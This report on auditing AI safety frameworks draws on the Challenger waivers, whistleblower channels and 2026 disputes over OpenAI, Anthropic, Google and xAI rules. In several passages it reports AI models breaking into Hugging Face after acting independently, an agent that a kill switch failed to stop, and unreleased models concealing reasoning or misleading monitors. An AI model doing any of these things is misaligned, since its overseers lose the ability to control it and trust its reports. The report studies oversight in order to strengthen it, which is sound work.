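Senior officials knew about the damage itself. Mulloy testified that he had told "everyone". Moore recalled hearing in July about the eroded nozzle rings and the new test pressure. On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall managers gave headquarters a full history of the erosion. They wrote that the lack of a good backup seal in the field joint was "most critical", but that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission judged that the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

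### Closing the problem on paper

During a monthly telephone conference in December 1985, Marshall staff asked Thiokol to close problems open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the erosion problems. His colleague Allan McDonald then sent the request to Marshall, noting that Thiokol would not fully resolve the erosion for some time. Rogers asked Russell why he would close a problem that his team was still trying to fix, and Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

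On 18 December 1985, Marshall's tracking staff recorded Thiokol's request to close the O-ring problem. They marked it closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the Challenger launch. Mulloy said this was a mistake. He had rejected the request, but the staff had acted on Thiokol's letter without waiting for his answer. Because the system showed the problem as closed, he said, nobody raised it as an open constraint at the reviews for Challenger.

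The dates only partly fit this explanation. Headquarters held its Challenger review on 15 January, so the 23 January entry cannot explain the silence there, though the December entry might. Mulloy and a colleague also testified that the constraint was still in force for Challenger and that they had waived it again, but the Commission found no record of a seventh waiver.

### The night before the launch

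On 27 January forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time, which alarmed Thiokol's engineers. In tests that imitated the opening of the joint, a ring at 100°F had stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy challenged the reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, then told the vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off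 his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection.

Lund later said the company had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, when it normally had to prove that the motor was ready. The managers had also compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings and saw no clear pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

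Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy considered the matter settled at project level. He argued that there was nothing to waive because NASA had no launch rule on joint temperature. Challenger launched the next morning with its joints at an estimated 31°F (−1°C).

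### Flawed decisions or a drifting standard?

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It thought the launch would have been "highly unlikely" if the people who made the decision had known all the facts. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the verdict on managers there and at Thiokol was that they knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, but neither warned senior shuttle officials nor acted promptly.

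The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She first suspected that managers had broken the rules and took the waivers as evidence, but she came to see the waivers as a formal procedure that managers were following. She called what went wrong the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people accept one departure from the expected result and then use it as the standard for judging the next. In her account, each cycle began with a sign of danger, after which staff officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched. Each decision looked reasonable to the people making it because they compared the new damage with the damage they had accepted before.

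The two explanations overlap. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette because managers lowered their standards a little after each safe return. But the explanations imply different remedies. Telling Aldrich and Moore about the constraint might have prevented the accident if the trouble was communication, but if the whole organisation had come to see erosion as normal, they might have accepted the same reasons Mulloy did.

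Officials at headquarters heard the O-ring history at the August briefing and the flights continued, which counts against the Commission's emphasis on communication. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work during its own inquiry, made a similar criticism and mainly blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors.

Vaughan's explanation also has weaknesses. It can make the outcome look like nobody's fault, although Mulloy's office did not pass on a constraint it was supposed to report. Not everyone regarded the damage as normal, either. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors of a catastrophe with "loss of human life", and in October another Thiokol engineer began a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" In Vaughan's defence, Boisjoly had accepted flights within past experience, and on the eve of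 the launch he objected to going beyond it. Normalisation is also easier to recognise after an accident, and the many cases in which engineers correctly accept an anomaly get little attention.

### Columbia and 3,233 waivers

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, with its crew of seven on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

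The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the shuttle had 4,222 items in the two most serious categories, Criticality 1 and 1R. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and NASA had left more than 36% of the waivers, over 1,100, unreviewed for the previous ten years. The number of waivers is weaker evidence of neglect than their age. The rules required a waiver whenever a critical part could not meet the standard, but a reason that was sound in 1990 may have depended on a test or a supplier that had since changed.

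The board recommended that an independent technical authority grant all waivers of technical standards, rather than the programme that had to meet the flight schedule. It also compared the foam with the O-rings and adopted much of Vaughan's explanation. She had worked with the board, so its agreement is not independent confirmation of her theory.

### Four tests of a repeated waiver

An auditor of AI releases could use the Challenger record to build four tests for any waiver that a developer keeps renewing.

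Mulloy waived the launch constraint six times in about six months, but by his account it was in force for seven shuttle flights. All six waivers are signed, so only a completeness test that starts from the list of flights and checks each for a waiver would reveal the missing seventh.

For each renewal, the auditor should ask what anyone had learned since the previous one and what result would have made the manager refuse. A safe return is weak evidence if the same fault appeared again, and the O-rings came back damaged or heated from five of the six flights between July and January. If nobody set a limit in advance, or the limit rose each time the damage did, the renewal was close to automatic.

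*The auditor should check that a closed problem was fixed.* The tracking staff had a letter with 17 reasons for closing the erosion problem, but no tested repair. The auditor should get the evidence that any closed entry needs and also find out who requested the closure. A drive to clear old entries is a warning sign, because the oldest problems may be the hardest to fix.

Mulloy said that everyone knew about the launch constraint, but Moore and Aldrich had never heard of it. An auditor should therefore ask senior officials what they were told, and compare the project's full analysis with the version that reached them. An official who had received only the one-page chart of February 1985 could truthfully say that he knew about the O-ring erosion and still not know that cold made it worse.

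## What if the company reinterprets or rewrites the rule instead of breaking it?

Lawrence Mulloy never broke the launch constraint as he understood it, because he read the rule more loosely than its text allowed. An AI developer can read its safety framework just as loosely. It can also change the text, because it writes the framework.

Suppose Heron's framework requires the biology filter to block "every known way round it" before release. On 29 May the company's lawyers decide that "known" means known to the public. Only the testers know the phrasing that beats the filter, so Heron complies under that reading. Nobody needs a waiver, the exception register stays empty, and every date is in order. An auditor who accepts the company's reading of the rule will always conclude that the launch complied.

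### What California's law adds

Under SB 53, a large developer that departs from its published framework or makes misleading statements about compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

The law's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A company that sincerely misreads its own rule may therefore have a defence for wrongly saying it complied, but not for failing to comply.

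SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company, so the choice of document matters. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. In her account, the compliance document defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. She writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has made most of the allegations below.

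### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the company's first launch to be treated as High in cybersecurity. The Preparedness Framework lists the risks and safeguards for that level in adjacent columns of a table. The safeguards include protection against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition attached. The risk column describes a model that gets round OpenAI's own controls, but only "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

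The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, OpenAI had written that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and OpenAI was confident it complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

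The critics' reading probably fits the text better, though less clearly than Calvin suggests. OpenAI headed the column "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it is reasonable to match each safeguard with a risk beside it, and the only misalignment risk there depends on autonomy. But OpenAI could easily have repeated the autonomy condition if it wanted that condition to limit the safeguard.

OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for whether the model had long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The evidence it published was mixed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours, but the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks run by Irregular, a security company. OpenAI also applied two standards of proof, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because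 it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it.

Whether OpenAI needed a waiver depended on how the rule was read. OpenAI wrote that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a report on the safeguards for internal deployment. If the critics are right about the rule, OpenAI needed a waiver to use the model widely inside the company without better monitoring.

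OpenAI's reading of the rule also limits what it can argue later. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, its models broke into Hugging Face in July after reportedly working independently for days, and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a report. It could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", but it could no longer easily argue that its models lacked autonomy.

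### Missing risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53. The framework sorts risks into four categories (cyber offence, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control) and describes up to three tiers for each. In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Forlini reported that the group stressed loss of control because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not assess it as a category.

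OpenAI repeated that it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations.

The new text gives OpenAI more room than the old one. The company promises to estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", so a tier missing from a system card does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its promise. But it also says it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. If it did so, there should be internal records for all three releases.

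The omission matters little for cybersecurity, because the description of tier 3 nearly repeats the Critical threshold that Astra had met. Most of loss of control has no comparable threshold to use as a substitute. An auditor would ask for the dated assessments and, if there are none, ask who decided that tiers were not "appropriate and practicable".

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and Grok Code Fast 1

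Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 the company released an updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons at length. It scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

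A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. That is plausible but unproven, because letting a model reason for longer can raise its score without changing its weights. The earlier version of Deep Think would also be a fairer comparison than Gemini 3 Pro. Google's two answers don't contradict each other, but the second makes the first less important, because if the extra tests were finished before 12 February, Google may have met its rule whichever model it used. The storage records and the dates of those tests would show whether it did.

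xAI's rule contained a number. In August 2025 it published a framework under which, in Gallagher's account, it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that loss of control may be a greater danger in models that act on a user's behalf, as coding models do. An auditor would look for the exemption in the text that was in force on launch day. If it was not there, the company had added a condition to a rule that was a week old.

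A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. If the test had 1,000 questions, chance alone could move a result by about three percentage points either way, so 49% would not show that the model's true rate was below 50%. The auditor should find out how many times xAI ran the test and whether it reported the first result.

SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1. It was in force for the other three disputes.

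### Has any regulator ruled on these disputes?

By early December 2026 no regulator appeared to have penalised a developer for misreading its own framework. In February the California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

After the Hugging Face incident, the California Attorney General's Office opened a formal investigation in August and announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 30 September, while continuing to monitor the whole industry's compliance with Californian law, according to its *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

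On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls on its models. A court could decide these claims without ruling on what OpenAI's framework meant, so the suit may leave the argument about "in conjunction with" unresolved.

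### Rewriting the rule: Anthropic's RSP 3.0

When a company openly rewrites a rule, a tester has no misinterpretation to find. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed language implying that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The company kept its existing safeguards but moved some future ones, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, into its recommendations for the whole industry.

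Anthropic gave two main reasons for rewriting the policy. It argued, as it had before, that a lone pause would leave less careful companies in the lead. It also said the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, since that could trigger a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

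The second reason matters more to an auditor. If a strict rule tempts staff to rate models as less capable than they are, some of the past reviews that found a model below the threshold are worth re-examining.

Critics object that the promise had value even if Anthropic was unlikely to keep it. GovAI's analysts explain that launching without adequate safeguards would have publicly broken the promise, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and still justifies the launch will attract less attention. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. The analysts were negative at first but became more positive, partly because the new Risk Reports cover models used only inside the company. They also pointed out that the old promise was never unconditional, since from its second version the policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was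 about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones.

A less noticed change concerned AI research. Under the old policy, a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic required a written case that its risks were acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one year. A model between the two thresholds would have needed the written case on 23 February but not on 24 February, the day Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its staff. Nothing public shows that Mythos Preview was in that range, but an auditor would want to see how Anthropic had rated it against the old threshold.

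### Testing an interpretation or a change

The auditor should save a dated copy of every version of the framework and record its hash, as ConductAtlas does from outside. The auditor should also save lists of changes, along with system cards and blog posts, since OpenAI put its reading of the Preparedness Framework in a note near the end of a system card. In May 2025 a journalist noticed that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do first. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes the company's reply that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had changed the system in October 2024. Anthropic had recorded this change in a marked-up document linked from its website, but not explicitly on the main page. The launch complied with the rule then in force,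 but outsiders learned only when the model launched that the promise had been dropped.

OpenAI published its note on the same day as the system card for the model that benefited from it, so the auditor should find out when someone first wrote the interpretation down. If an email from 2025 explains the safeguard in the same way, the note was a clarification. If the earliest record is from the last week of January 2026, after staff had seen the model's cybersecurity scores, the auditor should treat the interpretation as a decision about that model.

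A tester needs to know who approves changes to the rule. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI's legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and the company presents material ones to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. A new interpretation of unchanged wording may not count as an update. It would be sensible to require the same approval for relaxing a requirement by interpretation as for granting an exception to it.

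**An auditor can test the lawyers' reading against past launches.** Suppose testers at Heron's developer had privately found a way round a filter before each of six earlier launches. If the company repaired the filter every time, and delayed four of the launches to do it, its staff evidently thought that "known" included what only the testers knew. The lawyers' reading is then new, even if they believe they always meant it. If the company launched all six without a repair or a waiver, the lawyers' reading was its practice, and the auditor's problem is instead that the published rule misled everyone outside the company.

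The auditor should also check later launches against the company's interpretation. A company that exempts one coding model from an honesty limit should exempt the next one for the same reason, and a company that decides that autonomy triggers a rule should measure autonomy from then on.

A rule change made while a model awaits release should count as an exception. The waiting period should start when the first test results arrive, because from then on someone could know that the model would fail. The auditor checks the model against both versions of the rule.

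| Old rule | New rule | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Notes that the change did not affect this launch |
| Not met | Met | Looks for a register entry with a reason, an approver, conditions and an expiry date, as for a waiver |
| Met | Not met | Checks that the company met the stricter rule or approved an exception to it |
| Not met | Not met | Treats the launch as an ordinary departure |

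This test would apply to several real changes. OpenAI issued the second version of its Preparedness Framework "right before releasing" its o3 model, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a LessWrong post that objected to how the framework handles persuasion. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again while Astra awaited release. SB 53 does not prevent such changes. It gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change with its justification, so Heron's developer could change the rule on 28 May, launch on 1 June and publish the change and its justification on 27 June.

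### When the rule ought to change

A company needs to be able to revise its safety rules, because some rules are wrong and tests can soon stop measuring anything useful. Revisions can also add safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A company should be able to add requirements like these without filing an exception request.

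Many revisions relax some requirements and tighten others, so a rule that treats only relaxations as exceptions is hard to apply. Anthropic's version 3.0 dropped the pause and added the Risk Reports, and people disagree about which matters more. The auditor can avoid that argument by comparing how each clause of the two versions applies to the model awaiting release, and leaving the overall judgement to the board.

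Ambiguous rules are harder to handle. When a rule has two fair readings, the company could follow the stricter one for the current model and rewrite the rule for the next. Bad drafting would then sometimes delay a harmless model. Under this approach, OpenAI would also have had to either strengthen its monitoring before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely or record a waiver and disclose it, which seems a modest burden given that OpenAI itself had called the wording ambiguous.

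A strict auditor can also make frameworks worse. xAI's 50% limit was easy to check, and the company was caught breaking it within a week, while a promise to act "where appropriate and practicable" is almost impossible to break. If companies face penalties only for breaking clear rules, their lawyers will advise them to write vague ones. An auditor should therefore report rules that no launch could break as design weaknesses, even when every launch has complied.

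Gallagher proposes taking the drafting away from the companies, as in American accounting, where an independent board writes the standards under SEC supervision. She also reports Dean Ball's opposing argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. Companies could still dispute the meaning of outside rules, as Scott Sullivan did with his theory about WorldCom's leased capacity. But KPMG could compare that theory with standards that WorldCom had not written, and it rejected the theory within days.

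## How do tips, hotlines and departing staff reveal bypassed reviews?

When the lawyers reinterpreted Heron's biology rule, they left nothing in the records for an auditor to find. The testers know the filter is faulty, but the auditor will learn of it only if one of them speaks up and the message reaches someone who will act on it.

### How fraud comes to light

The best figures on tips come from fraud investigators. In *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), tips exposed 43% of 2,402 frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. Employees sent 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%.

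Senior people are harder to catch. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight months for frauds by ordinary employees. Investigators named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of all cases.

Organisations with a hotline lost a median of $100,000 per fraud and took about 12 months to detect it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The hotline may not be the reason, because larger organisations were more likely to have one and also much more likely to have internal auditors and surprise audits. Of organisations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline, compared with about a quarter of smaller ones.

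ACFE's claim about training is weaker. It reports that employees with fraud training were more than twice as likely to send a tip that exposed a fraud. It bases this on the 71% of employees sending such tips who had been trained. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so trained staff would have sent about two-thirds of the tips even if training had no effect. When this is taken into account, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely to send one.

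From July to September 2025, ACFE surveyed certified fraud examiners online, asking each to describe the largest fraud they had investigated since January 2024. It could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. Examiners had to have finished the investigation and be reasonably sure who was responsible, so the survey leaves out undetected frauds and tips that could not be confirmed.

The figures may not carry over to safety reviews. A customer who receives a false invoice has reason to complain, but a customer who uses Heron cannot tell whether the panel reviewed it. Fraud usually costs the company money, whereas skipping a review may help it meet a launch date, so a tester who objects may seem disloyal. But a launch involves many people, so more of them may notice a missing step. No one appears to have counted how AI developers discover their lapses. At least one discovery began with an outside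 tip to Anthropic that contractors had unauthorised access to its models.

### Where staff can report

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes three channels for staff to raise safety concerns. They are an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is where a report of a bypassed review belongs.

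Anthropic published its policy on that channel in December 2025. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises insiders at AI companies, describes how the channel worked then. Staff could report anonymously through a platform from NAVEX, an outside company. Each reporter got a password for reading replies and adding information, so investigators could question them without knowing who they were. Board members could also use the channel, and research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models apparently could too. The channel covered only the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic had not published its policies on other misconduct.

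Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer by default. In the December version, reports about that officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president instead. Under the February 2026 version, the board receives quarterly updates.

By default, a complaint about a bad approval may go to the person it concerns, because the officer and the chief executive normally approve the company's Risk Reports. A tester who writes that a Risk Report omitted her results may not know whether the officer removed them or never saw them. The president is also a senior executive, so a report about the chief executive could stay with management until the next board update. Anthropic could reduce this risk by automatically copying every report to a director.

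An informal conversation does not count as a report under Anthropic's policy. This makes it clear when the formal process begins, but a tester who mentions a filter fault to her manager over lunch has not started it. In ACFE's survey, whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor (32%). An auditor who reads only the channel's log will miss these conversations unless managers pass them on.

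In the January version of its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) tells managers to escalate concerns promptly. Staff can also go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous reports.

OpenAI handles misconduct reports differently from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes intentional violations of the company's safety policies. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke the law or a company policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and provide an update within 30 days.

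Safety concerns at OpenAI include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. Compliance staff consult specialists to determine whether "the right decision makers" had enough information, and may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI does not consider this review a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

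Someone who sees that a launch went ahead without a required test may not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose, so she may report it as a safety concern rather than as a bypass. Compliance may then conclude that the right people made the decision and close the matter without looking for a missing approval. An auditor should therefore reread the closed safety concerns for any that describe a possible bypass.

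AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive published by any frontier AI company. But AIWI found no way to appeal an outcome and no separate path for reports about senior leaders, and it could not tell how independent Compliance is from executives. Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published their policies by then. xAI had said in a survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that it had a policy but kept it private.

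### What the law protects

California's SB 53 protects *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. Since the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, bypassing a review could violate it.

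Large developers must also run an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, report to officers and directors every quarter and give staff an annual notice of their rights. AIWI found no commitment to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or annual notice in OpenAI's policy, though it noted that OpenAI might do these things in practice.

A member of the biology testing team is probably a covered employee, but a salesperson who notices that customers had access before the approval probably is not. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. An older Californian law fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to the authorities or a superior. OpenAI lets all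 its staff use its anonymous channel, but AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court.

The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. Congress had not passed the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act by January 2026 and does not appear to have passed it since. The Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation does not cover people who report inside their company but not to the SEC.

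That gap matters because most people report internally first. AIWI, citing SEC figures, puts the share at 75% in successful cases from 2021 and 95% in the retaliation cases the SEC documented. The second figure may be higher partly because employers can retaliate only against people they can identify.

According to OpenAI's summary, the EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers. It protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that the EU AI Act and SB 53 also mandate whistleblower protections.

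Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares, which it had done by late November 2026, when The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* described its stock-market debut as recent. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed within weeks of WorldCom's collapse, requires a listed company's audit committee to provide a confidential, anonymous channel for employees' concerns about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. It would not require the committee to accept a report about a skipped biology test.

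The act's protection against retaliation may apply more broadly because it covers reports of suspected securities fraud. Suppose Heron's developer is publicly traded and has told investors that the panel reviews every model. An employee who reports that this statement was false might be protected if it could matter to investors. If she reports only that the panel did not review Heron, she would have to rely on other laws.

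### What departing staff have said

Former employees may speak more freely than current ones. When they make claims about a particular launch, an auditor can check those claims against records. Rosie Campbell's testimony about GPT-4 in India was one such claim, and Microsoft had already confirmed the main fact. Most of the accounts from the autumn of 2026 are about a company's culture. These can help an auditor decide where to look, but they cannot establish that a launch bypassed its review.

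David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he believed was needed.

Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an AI agent. OpenAI replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It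 also said it was working with more outside evaluators, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

In the passages these reports quote, no one accuses OpenAI of releasing a particular model without its review. Robinson's complaint is largely about how OpenAI designed its process, so he could be right about the culture even if every launch followed the rules. But few people are better placed to answer questions about particular launches. For each of the 12 launches, an auditor could ask him when he received the last test result, whether he finished the report before the approval, and whether anyone asked him to remove something.

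Three other former employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that OpenAI had fired them on pretexts, to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports both accounts). An internal auditor could compare when they raised concerns with when the company began investigating them, and check how OpenAI had treated other people who mishandled similar information. The findings would also matter for the reporting channels, because staff who think colleagues were fired for speaking up are less likely to speak up themselves.

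On 24 November, Axios reported on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and some of the people interviewed wanted training to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

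The concerns, as summarised in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, were general, and less specific than those of the two OpenAI employees who had emailed executives about monitoring. Many of the two dozen sources may also have heard about the same test from the same colleague, so there may be fewer than two dozen witnesses. But an auditor can follow up the claim about misleading explanations by checking which reviews relied on a model's written reasoning as evidence that the model was safe.

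### Turning a tip into evidence

A sincere tip can still be wrong, so the auditor needs to find records that would show whether it is true. Suppose a message arrives on 4 June: "Everyone knows the biology tests on Heron were a joke."

1. **Make the claim specific.** The auditor asks through the platform what the sender saw, and when. She replies that only 6 of the 30 planned participants had finished the study with novices when the panel met. The claim to test becomes: "On 30 May the panel's file presented the study as complete, but only six participants had finished it."
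2. **Decide what would prove it right or wrong.** Payments to participants, laboratory bookings and the raw results should all show how many people had finished. The version of the report that the panel received will show what it was told.
3. **Copy the records before asking anyone about them.** Once people know about the question, someone may tidy the file.
4. **Hear the other side.** The head of testing may know of a second laboratory whose results the sender never saw.

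The records may support only half of the claim. If six people had finished and the report gave that number, the panel knew that the study was incomplete, and the auditor would look for an approved exception. If six had finished but the report gave the number as 30, the auditor would find out who wrote it and whether a senior person had asked for it. If 30 had finished, the tip was wrong, and the auditor should tell the sender why.

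An auditor's requests can expose the person who sent a tip. If four people ran the study and the auditor asks for its records two days after the message, an executive who suspects a tip has only four names to consider. The auditor can hide which launch prompted the request by asking for the test records of every launch that quarter. If only one person could have known the reported fact, the auditor should ask her before going any further.

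The final report should rest on the payments and the results, without quoting or mentioning the message. This protects the sender and makes the finding harder to dismiss, because nobody can answer it by questioning her motives.

### Testing the channel

An auditor can test a reporting channel much as they test a release tool.

| Test | What the auditor does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Trial report | Sends an invented but plausible concern | Nobody replies, or nobody looks for records |
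| Routing | Sends a trial report about the person who normally receives reports | That person sees it |
| Response times | Compares the dates of reports and replies with the company's targets | Reports about executives take longest |
| Closed reports | Looks again at the evidence behind a sample of them | Someone closed a report after asking only the person it accused |
| Exit interviews | Compares leavers' concerns with the channel's log | The log omits many of them |
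| Exit terms | Reads the agreements that leavers signed | A clause discourages them from talking to regulators |

The auditor should arrange trial reports with a director, because if the managers who run the channel knew about them, they would know which reports to handle well. Each trial report should describe an invented launch, and the auditor should end the trial before anyone questions a real employee. Too many trials could lead staff to dismiss a genuine report as another test, so one or two a year are probably enough.

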